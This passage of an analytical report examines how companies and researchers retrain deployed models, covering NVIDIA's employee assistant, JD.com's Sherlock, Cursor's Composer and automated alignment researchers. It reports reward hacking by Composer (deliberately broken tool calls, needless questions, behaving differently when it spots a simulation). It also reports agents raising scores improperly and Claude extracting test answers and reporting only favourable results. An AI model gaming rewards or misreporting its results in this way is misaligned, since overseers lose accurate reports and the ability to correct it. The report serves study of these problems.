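Training makes such copying likely. NVIDIA's own employee assistant once sent the question "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" to the part of the system that handles public holidays instead of the part that handles company policies. Under the blueprint, that wrong choice could enter the training set as a correct answer, and similar choices could enter the test set, where a student model that had learned the mistake would score higher for repeating it. If a company trained many student models on the same log, all of them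 could learn the mistake.

The judge can introduce a further bias. Research from 2025 on "preference leakage" found that LLM judges favor students trained on data from a model related to the judge. A student may pick up its teacher's phrasing and habits, and a related judge might rate these highly because they are familiar. NVIDIA's *Understanding GPU Compatibility and Cost for AI Data Flywheel Workloads* (2025) gives Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as its example of a judge that a company can run itself. That model was also the teacher in the customer-support demonstration. A company that followed both examples would use one model to write the training answers, supply the test answers and grade the student.

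The bias probably matters less for tool calls, where ordinary software can compare function names, than for chat or summaries, where the judge has to rate how similar two texts are. Using a judge from another developer would reduce the bias, but someone would still have to check a sample of the answers independently to find the teacher's mistakes.

### NVIDIA's employee assistant

NVIDIA did involve people in this way when it retrained parts of NVInfo, its assistant for employees' questions about benefits, policies, IT and other company matters. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. A router, originally Llama 3.1 70B, reads each question and passes it to one of seven specialized components. More than 30,000 employees have access to the assistant, and about 800 use it each week.

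Over three months, the team collected 1,224 ratings, 729 positive and 495 negative. In a talk on the project, *Effective AI Agents Need Data Flywheels, Not The Next Biggest LLM*, Arunagiri (2025) says that NVIDIA circulated a feedback form asking employees to submit questions, so the ratings may not be typical of everyday use.

A negative rating does not identify the cause of a bad answer. The router may have chosen the wrong component, or a later step may have missed the right document or invented a fact. An LLM judge examined the 495 complaints and attributed 140 of them to the router. People who knew the subject matter then checked those 140 and confirmed only 32.

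The judge was therefore wrong about 108 of the 140, or 77%. Shukla and colleagues call its results excellent and credit it with "accurately detecting routing errors at a rate of 77%". They appear to have mistaken the share of false alarms for the share of correct detections, which was 23%. If the team had trained on the judge's verdicts, the data would have contained more than three wrong corrections for every right one. The experts' check prevented this before training. The reported check covers the cases the judge flagged, so the number of routing errors the judge missed is unknown.

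The 32 corrections joined 729 other examples. After removing duplicates, the team had 685, of which it used 60% for training and 40%, about 274, for testing. The results were:

| Router model | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuned | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
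| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 94% | not reported |

Fine-tuning let the 8-billion-parameter model match the large one, but the speed gain came entirely from its smaller size. Its starting score of 14% was low partly because the team had written the prompt for the large model.

The matching scores of 96% may be weak evidence that the new router fixed the old one's mistakes. There are 729 other examples, the same as the number of positive ratings, so they probably record the old router's choices in answers that employees liked. In that case, the old router would be right about 729 of the 761 original examples, or 96%, because of how the team built the dataset. A new router that copied all of the old router's choices, including the 32 mistakes, would also score 96%. Arunagiri presents the old router's score as an earlier measurement, so it may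 come from other questions. Shukla and colleagues show that the new router handles the Canadian vacation question correctly, but they do not report its overall accuracy on the corrected questions.

The practical benefit for employees was probably small. Answers took about 12 seconds on average, and the new router cut that by less than 0.2 seconds. By the team's main count, routing errors caused 26 of the 495 complaints, or about 5%. (The paper doesn't explain why this count differs from the 32 confirmed cases.) NVIDIA still gains from running a much smaller model.

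The team also retrained the component that rewrites questions as search queries. It had expanded "RESS" (Real Estate and Site Services) as "Resource Planning". People read 250 complaints, found ten faulty rewrites and chose four as examples. Llama 3.1 405B then wrote about 5,000 more. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these scored 77.5%, compared with 73.8% for the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. It also cut the time from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds.

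The test questions came from the same synthetic set as the training examples, so the score would not reveal a mistake repeated throughout the set. Shukla and colleagues found that reading complaints by hand was too slow to continue at a larger scale. They hope to automate more of this work, although their experience with the routing judge suggests that people would still need to check a sample.

In Arunagiri's account, an administrator or engineer promotes a model once it reaches the target accuracy. Shukla and colleagues recommend canary releases and a clear rollback procedure. NVIDIA also maintains a regression set of about 300 questions with verified answers, on which the old assistant scored 4.2 out of 5 for correctness. The paper gives no score for the new version and no complaint rate after the change, so the effect on the answers employees receive is unknown.

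### Sherlock's daily corrections

Sherlock reviews suspected fraud at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. People correct its answers as part of their daily work, but each retraining starts automatically when a performance metric falls. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes no test or human approval required before a new version is released.

For each case, a small language model examines orders, addresses and links between accounts, lists the suspicious signs and classifies the activity as malicious or benign. It then checks its analysis against a knowledge base that human experts have reviewed. In one case, nine accounts had ordered coffee through the same internet address, which looked like the work of bots. The knowledge base included the fact that office workers often share a connection, and the model changed its verdict to benign. Operators can change Sherlock's answers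 without retraining by adding an entry at any time.

A human expert reviews the analysis and briefly corrects any mistakes. A language model, the teacher, then turns the expert's conclusions into a training example by writing a first-person account that raises each suspicion and explains why the expert accepted or rejected it. For the first 5,000 cases, the teacher was JoyAI-750B, a large model built by JD.com, and 15 senior experts edited its accounts. Lu and colleagues say that Sherlock builds later examples automatically from the corrections. The expert's conclusion limits what the teacher can get wrong, but the teacher still has to guess the expert's reasons, so the student model could learn a plausible but false explanation for a correct verdict.

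The student first learns to imitate these examples and then trains on pairs of answers. In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer based on the expert's conclusion and $y_l$ is the system's own preliminary answer. The method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

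where $x$ is the case, $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\beta$ is a fixed scale, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both values of $h$ are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises $h(y_w)$ to 1 and lowers $h(y_l)$ to −1, the loss falls to about 0.13. The student thus learns both to prefer the expert's conclusion and to avoid its earlier error.

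### The acceptance rate as a trigger

Sherlock decides when to retrain from its Expert Acceptance Rate. Lu and colleagues give no formula, but the natural reading is

$$\text{EAR}_7 = \frac{\text{analyses that experts accepted in the last 7 days}}{\text{analyses that experts reviewed in the last 7 days}}.$$

They also do not explain whether an analysis counts as accepted when the expert agrees with the verdict but corrects one of the reasons. Retraining starts when the rate drops 5% below the level where it stabilized after the previous update. If that level was 82%, the threshold is about 78% for a relative drop of 5%, or 77% for a drop of 5 percentage points.

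Averaging over a week prevents one unusual day from starting a retraining, but it also delays the response to a real drop. If acceptance suddenly fell from 82% to 72% and the number of cases per day stayed constant, the average would fall below the 78% threshold on the third day. Experts would see the faulty analyses in the meantime and could correct them, whereas a customer who gets a wrong answer from the bank's app has no expert to catch the error.

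JD.com compared Sherlock with its older system in a randomized trial that sent 80% of live requests to Sherlock. Experts accepted 82% of Sherlock's analyses and 31% of the older system's. Average review time fell from 15.24 to 3.13 minutes, and the number of cases reviewed per day rose from 945 to 4,600. By these figures, experts spent about 240 hours a day on reviews with either system, so the increase in cases matches the time saved on each one.

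However, the difference in acceptance rates, 82% against 31%, is only weak evidence that Sherlock's verdicts were better. In a separate test on 1,000 cases with expert labels, the older system had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the better version of Sherlock. The older system wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases, compared with Sherlock's 10%, while Sherlock found slightly more of the fraud, at 84% against 82%. The older system justified its verdicts with standard templates, while Sherlock wrote an explanation for each case. Experts may have accepted Sherlock's work more often mainly because its explanations were more useful. A well-written explanation could also persuade a hurried expert to accept a wrong verdict, which would then enter the training data as correct.

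Over 90 days, the falling acceptance rate triggered retraining twice. After the first retraining, on about day 32, acceptance climbed for roughly a week and settled at 86%. After the second, it reached 87%. Lu and colleagues attribute the recoveries to retraining and see no sign of catastrophic forgetting. The evidence for both claims is limited because they did not run an unretrained version for comparison. Operators could also update the knowledge base during this period, and one overall rate could hide a decline on a less common type of fraud.

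The trigger also handles updates that make the model worse poorly, because it compares the current acceptance rate with the stable level after the latest update. If a model settled at 80% instead of 87%, 80% would become the new baseline, and acceptance would have to fall to about 76% before Sherlock retrained again. Even then, the response Lu and colleagues describe is to train the model again rather than restore the earlier checkpoint.

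## Cursor's Composer: new weights for users as often as every five hours

Sherlock retrained twice in 90 days, while Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described a loop that can release a new version of its model several times a day. The model, Composer, is a coding agent that searches code, edits files and runs commands to make the changes a programmer asks for. In this loop, Composer learns from programmers' reactions to its work, not from examples written by a teacher. The case is therefore evidence about releasing retrained models, but not about what happens when a teacher's data is wrong.

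Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor retrains Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026. In reinforcement learning (RL), the training software gives each of the model's actions a number, called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely.

### One five-hour cycle

The cycle starts in Cursor's editor, which records how programmers respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the reactions into rewards, using a formula it hasn't published. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano described the signals only as signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an answer. They probably include whether an edit stayed in the code and whether the user's next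 message was a complaint, since Cursor reports both as measures of success.

The training software then adjusts all of Composer's weights, rather than training only a LoRA adapter, which would take less compute. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting candidate may be worse than the old version in unexpected ways. Cursor runs it through several evaluation suites to look for "significant regressions".

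The main suite is CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. Cursor's research team reports in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that the median task description is 390 characters long, while the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code. Other suites test how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that need an answer but no edit. Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that AI agents grade the CursorBench solutions and that Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months. At one release every five hours, Cursor could test more than 400 checkpoints on the same tasks in three months.

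If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. Deployment is quick. Cassano says the live loop transfers weights with the same technology as Cursor's simulated training, which sends only the differences between versions. For a trillion-parameter model, those differences come to a few gigabytes.

Jackson and colleagues write "we deploy the checkpoint" without saying whether an engineer or a script approves it. An engineer could look over the test scores in a few minutes but could not read all the data. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, which would take one person about 50,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

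### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

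$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so a model that maximizes its reward makes a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a one-in-four chance of accepting it. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

To raise the average reward $J$, the training software estimates how $J$ changes with the weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

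Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action. The average is over actions taken by the current model, which engineers call "on-policy" data. After an update, the formula doesn't hold for data from the previous model without a correction.

Suppose programmers complain that Composer's edits are too long, and an update shortens them. A second update on the same complaints would shorten the edits again, even if they were already the right length. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as a reason to keep the data fresh.

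Release is a step in the training, because Cursor has to release each version to users to collect data for the next. With Tab, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather that data. A day of human review before each Composer release would cut the number of updates from nearly five a day to fewer than one. It wouldn't spoil the data, because the next batch would still come from whichever version was in use.

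Live training also needs a lot of data for each update. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies part of Cursor's infrastructure, explains in Sequoia Capital's interview that engineers can run the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation and compare the results. A real request gives them only one attempt and one reaction, which may depend more on the programmer's mood than on the code.

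The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Programmers benefited almost entirely from fewer unwanted interruptions.

### What the Composer 1.5 test measured

Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, on an earlier model called Composer 1.5. Jackson and colleagues report that edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time (latency) fell by 10.3%. They don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. They also don't report the number of users, the length of the test, the number of training cycles behind the gains or a margin of error, so it's unclear how much of the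 gains might be due to chance.

The first two measures probably overlap with the reward. If so, the test shows that training improved what it was designed to improve, which is weaker evidence than an independent measure of quality would be. None of the figures measures whether the code was correct or secure. An edit that introduces a security hole can count as a success, since it may stay in the code for months if nobody notices the hole.

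The figures also omit how often Composer attempted an edit. A model that avoids difficult edits would have a larger share of its edits survive, and it would often reply faster. Nothing in the post suggests that this explains the Composer 1.5 results, but live training did push Composer toward avoiding difficult edits at least once.

### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking is behavior that earns a better reward without doing what the designers wanted. The first case arose from routine data cleaning. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid calls, which fail. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it would never receive a negative reward if it deliberately made a broken call on a task it would probably fail.

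The way training updates probabilities can explain this, even if the model had no plan. On a hard task, an honest attempt usually failed and received a negative reward, so each update made honest attempts less likely. Broken calls never entered the training data, so they were never penalized. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, broken calls gained some of the probability that honest attempts lost.

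Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say who noticed, how many users were affected or whether the faulty checkpoints had passed the evaluation suites. An accuracy score would have been a poor way to detect the problem, because the broken calls appeared on tasks that Composer was likely to fail anyway. A count of invalid calls would have shown it much sooner.

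The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of writing code. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Tab's reward deliberately lets the model avoid a penalty too, by giving zero when it shows nothing, but the 0.75 for an accepted suggestion gives it an incentive to make suggestions. Composer's reward apparently lacked a strong enough incentive to edit.

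Cursor caught this one through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues show a chart of Composer's editing rate over time and say they changed the reward function to stabilize it, but they don't give the new formula or report what the evaluation suites showed. One of the suites in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* checks that the model avoids edits when a user only wants an answer, and a model that had become reluctant to edit could do well on it. CursorBench should penalize a model for asking a question instead of giving a solution, though again only slightly if the edit would have been wrong. Someone also had to judge that the decline was a fault, since a modest fall in editing could have been an improvement.

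Jackson and colleagues don't mention restoring an earlier checkpoint in either case. As with a faulty dataset, restoring one would not by itself have removed the cause. People had to change how the pipeline scored the data, and the five-hour cycle has no step for changing the scoring.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so on this view each hack becomes a "bug report" for Cursor. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

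That last claim is true, but its condition held in neither case. The second case fits the argument especially poorly. Programmers who wanted an edit presumably disliked needless questions, yet the trend stopped because of Cursor's monitoring, not their reactions.

The argument holds for harms that users notice soon, blame on Composer and penalize in a way the pipeline records. Most sessions are short enough that Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A flaw that appears months later, perhaps to a different programmer, comes too late to affect that feedback. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, pointed out that people also accept code because correcting it would be more work. Training that counts this as approval would favor code just good enough to leave alone. User approval also misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o in 2025.

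Another commenter asked whether a few users could teach Composer to recommend a malicious software package by repeatedly choosing it. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that this had happened. Cursor's large batches would probably dilute the influence of such a group on common tasks, but the attackers might supply most of the data for a rare task.

Simulated training also has more safeguards than the argument implies. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks that Cursor found with AI monitoring tools during training on synthetic programming tasks. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Earlier, during Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor's researchers noticed the model putting long chains of reasoning into code comments, and they added rewards to correct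 such habits.

Live use still provides evidence that a simulation can't. Cassano says models sometimes recognize a simulated environment and behave differently in it. Jain reports that experiments on live traffic catch regressions that offline suites miss, such as work that passes a grader but that developers find worse to use. But Dzhulgakov notes that bad attempts in live use reach users, instead of just wasting some computing time as they would in a simulation.

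### A model with a hint as its own teacher

In part of its training, Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, learns from a teacher that is the same model with a hint. Suppose Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then finishes a long task successfully. The mistake barely changes the reward for the whole task. Cursor therefore goes back to the point of the error and inserts a short reminder that lists the available tools. With the reminder in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to come closer to those probabilities without the reminder.

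Cursor doesn't publish the full formula, but a natural form is

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, h, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the session up to that turn, $h$ is the hint, $y_{<t}$ is what the model has already written in the turn and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The training software holds the first distribution fixed and changes the second. If the model gave the missing tool a probability of 0.30 without the hint and 0.02 with it, training would push the 0.30 down toward 0.02.

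The teacher's only advantage is the hint, so a wrong hint would train the wrong behavior at the chosen point. Cursor writes that "we construct" the hints, which could mean that either engineers or another model write them. Cursor used the method for tool calls, coding style and communication.

Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of them, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests show whether Composer succeeded, so this method depends less on a model's judgment than Pioneer's or NVIDIA's. Cursor doesn't say whether it uses the hints or the synthetic tasks in the five-hour loop.

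### Longer tasks and later releases

The five-hour cycle may not last. In the podcast, recorded shortly after Composer 2 came out, Cassano said that Cursor was still releasing live updates every few hours and trying to shorten the interval. He expected to lengthen it again later, because an agent that works alone for hours gets user feedback only at the end. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer, since the user judges finished work.

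Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. Each version would have fewer users to notice its faults. Some Hacker News commenters worried that frequent updates to even a single model would change its behavior in the middle of a project.

Cursor's more recent announcements are about named releases. In July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the product was renamed Grok Build in November. The announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention live retraining, so it is unclear whether that model was updated every few hours after its release.

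## AutoMaster and Anthropic's automated researchers: agents that design another model's training

When Composer learned the wrong behavior from Cursor's reward, people had to change the reward. In several research systems from 2026, an agent makes some of these design decisions. It may choose what a teacher demonstrates, what data the student sees or which loss the student minimizes, and it revises the choice after testing the student. All the results below come from experiments, and none of these systems updated a model that customers were using.

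### AutoMaster and the teacher's habits

A student model that imitates a teacher's successful work also picks up the teacher's bad habits. *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher that had to repair a program that sometimes froze. The teacher tested its repair with only five runs, all using four parallel workers. A filter that keeps every success would keep this demonstration, and the student would learn to test its own repairs just as superficially.

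In AutoMaster, a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, works through tasks, and a student model with 4 or 9 billion parameters trains on the record of the teacher's reasoning and actions. An agent, GPT-6 Astra, runs the experiment. It can't change the teacher's weights, so it writes "skills", which are instructions for situations that recur across tasks, and adds them to the teacher's prompt. For example, with such guidance, the teacher tested a repaired program with one, two, four and eight workers.

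In each round, the agent reads records of earlier work, looks for habits worth changing and tries a new skill on a few tasks. If the skill helps, the teacher applies it to many more tasks, and the agent selects 512 demonstrations for training. Like Pioneer Agent, AutoMaster trains every new student from the original checkpoint. It then tests the student without access to any skills and gives the agent the scores and the full record of each attempt.

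The software links each test result to the student's training set and to the skills behind the demonstrations. If students keep stopping after one superficial test, the agent can check whether the teacher ever demonstrated anything better. If the teacher never did, the skill needs rewriting. If it did, but few of those demonstrations entered the training set, the agent should change how it selects them.

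Chen, Sun and colleagues compared AutoMaster with plain imitation, in which the student trains on 512 randomly chosen successful attempts by the unguided teacher. They tested both methods on 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), 185 difficult web searches (BrowseComp) and 50 software projects (Doc2Repo). Scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points over plain imitation.

| Test and student size | Untrained | Plain imitation | AutoMaster | Gain | 95% interval |
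|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 4B | 15.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 5.6 | 1.1 to 10.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, 9B | 25.5 | 26.6 | 35.6 | 9.0 | 2.3 to 16.1 |
| BrowseComp, 4B | 33.7 | 43.2 | 46.1 | 2.9 | −1.1 to 6.9 |
| BrowseComp, 9B | 35.5 | 46.9 | 51.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 8.8 |
| Doc2Repo, 4B | 21.4 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 1.4 | −1.9 to 5.3 |
| Doc2Repo, 9B | 33.4 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 8.9 |

Two of the six intervals, those for the smaller student on BrowseComp and Doc2Repo, include zero, so those gains could be chance. On Terminal-Bench, the smaller student scored lower than with plain imitation when the agent only wrote skills (20.2%) or only selected demonstrations (17.6%).

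The comparison also favors AutoMaster. Plain imitation had one try, while the agent had five rounds, read the student's attempts at the test tasks between rounds, and chose its final checkpoint by the scores on these same tests. The first round is a fairer measure, because by then the agent had seen only training tasks. The best later rounds beat it by 2.2 to 4.9 points, which in most cases is a large part of the gain. Still, the 9-billion-parameter students beat plain imitation on all three tests in every round. On BrowseComp, their lead was about two points in the first round and 4.7 with the final checkpoint. Chen, Sun and colleagues don't report whether the students lost other abilities.

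### CUA-Master and the choice of annotator

AutoMaster uses the same strong teacher model throughout. A company might prefer to save money by having its latest student model take over the teacher's work. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CUA-Master* with a 27-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through mouse clicks, typing and commands.

Their annotator, usually a more powerful model, prepares the training data. It divides tutorial videos into tasks, labels each click, composes new tasks, writes checks for whether an attempt succeeded, and diagnoses failures. The student trains by imitation in three rounds, each starting from the same base model, as the dataset grows from 63,000 to 115,000 tasks. The student's weaknesses in one round guide the choice of data for the next. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, the student scored 80.2 on OSWorld Verified, a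 test of computer use, compared with 54.6 for the base model.

Yu and colleagues then varied the annotator and found that stronger annotators produced larger gains throughout. When the student from each round annotated the data for the next, performance still improved, but by less. They conclude that the annotator's ability limits the quality of the data.

The experiment doesn't show whether training a model on its own annotations is harmful in itself. The student was probably also a weaker annotator than the others, and a weak annotator can both mislabel a task and write a faulty check that accepts the mistake. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the student with an unrelated model of equal ability.

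### Anthropic's automated researchers

In Anthropic's experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and prohibited the stronger model from writing the student's answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they asked agents to find training methods that correct ten kinds of unwanted behavior. Their results are probably the best evidence so far that models can correct other models' behavior.

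The work follows two earlier projects with Anthropic researchers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human involvement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents studied how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

In the new study, each failure had three to five tests on which the agents tried to improve the students' performance, and one held-out test that the agents never saw. The students were public models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

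| Failure | Behavior to correct | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for needless advantage | New text games |
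| Deception | Stating what the model knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal data | Cases under EU data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Pursuing a score over what the user wants | Choices between points and ethics in games |
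| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature, propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another copy of Opus approved the code, the agent trained the student for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the student and posted the score for all five agents to see.

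The agents could use almost any training method, including fine-tuning a LoRA adapter, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering the student's internal activations. They could build their own data or take it from public sources, but they could not use test data or any answers written by themselves or by a model larger than the student.

For each test, the score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the method closed:

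$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the untrained student's result and $s$ the new one. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the tests, which punishes uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If one test doesn't improve, the score is zero.

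### What the agents repaired

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The gains extended beyond the tests the agents could see. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained student on all ten held-out tests, and the improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios, converses with the student and grades its worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired students did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, but the size of the improvement varied widely. For prompt injection, the grade improved from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it improved only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the possible improvement, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the visible tests. A method from the middle of the deception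 leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner.

About three-quarters of the methods used the student's own answers for training. Self-annotation gave weak results in CUA-Master, but the tasks differ. A student that says Sydney is Australia's capital because a user insists on it may still answer "Canberra" to a neutral question, and that answer can serve as the correction.

The winning method for deception used this idea by pairing prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The student learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so that it wouldn't contradict everything a user said.

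For sycophancy, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of data. Agents that could use any data the rules allowed, but could train the student only by ordinary imitation, closed 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the student to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents with a free choice of method closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that a retraining loop that can only write new examples may miss a more effective fix.

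### What the tests let through

The agents' success depended on having several tests. When a team working on prompt injection had only one, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but closed only 2.0% on a second test and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different single test, trained and scored 453 methods, but their best methods hardly changed the average result on held-out tests. If a retraining loop uses only one test to decide whether to release a model, the model could therefore improve a lot on that test and barely improve elsewhere.

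The check on general ability was also loose. It covered knowledge, school mathematics and following exact instructions, and rejected a student only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a student could lose around 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain all ten, even though some of the students share a base model.

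Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) claims that the fixes preserve general capability, while the version of the paper with the narrower title says "largely preserving", which fits the results better.

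In a larger experiment with a stricter check, twelve agents spent a week working on ten safety problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring candidate reached 48.0 on the combined safety score but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. The best candidate that passed every check reached 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The check caught this shortcut because the researchers had expected it and measured refusals from the start.

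### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules, and the team then implemented it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

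Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. When a method scored zero because it harmed one test, an agent could find the cause and try again, but a person had to keep the score. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

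The size of the agents' lead over people on deception depends on which results are compared. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the first figure averages the agents' best results across several runs, while the second averages all the human proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human method closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

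Cost isn't decisive either. An agent costs about \$4 an hour to run and a researcher costs \$150, but five agents working for 48 hours cost \$960, excluding graphics processors, while a single human idea costs at most \$1,200. The agents do, however, test many methods for that sum.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began without a human idea as in 30 runs that began with one. When five agents began from five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that people should choose or build the tests and refine the methods that agents find.

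### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

In the experiment closest to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet could only create training data, not change the method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

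The early checkpoint had already received some safety training, so the final model's safety didn't come only from the 2,400 examples. Sonnet used Petri to choose its solutions, and the final comparison used Petri too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The version of Opus that customers received came from Anthropic's own training.

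### Agents that cheat

An agent told to raise a score may do so without improving the student. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents can automate the training of language models, and reported that some raised their scores by improper means. Anthropic had also seen its own model, Claude, extract test answers from a remote service and report only its favorable results.

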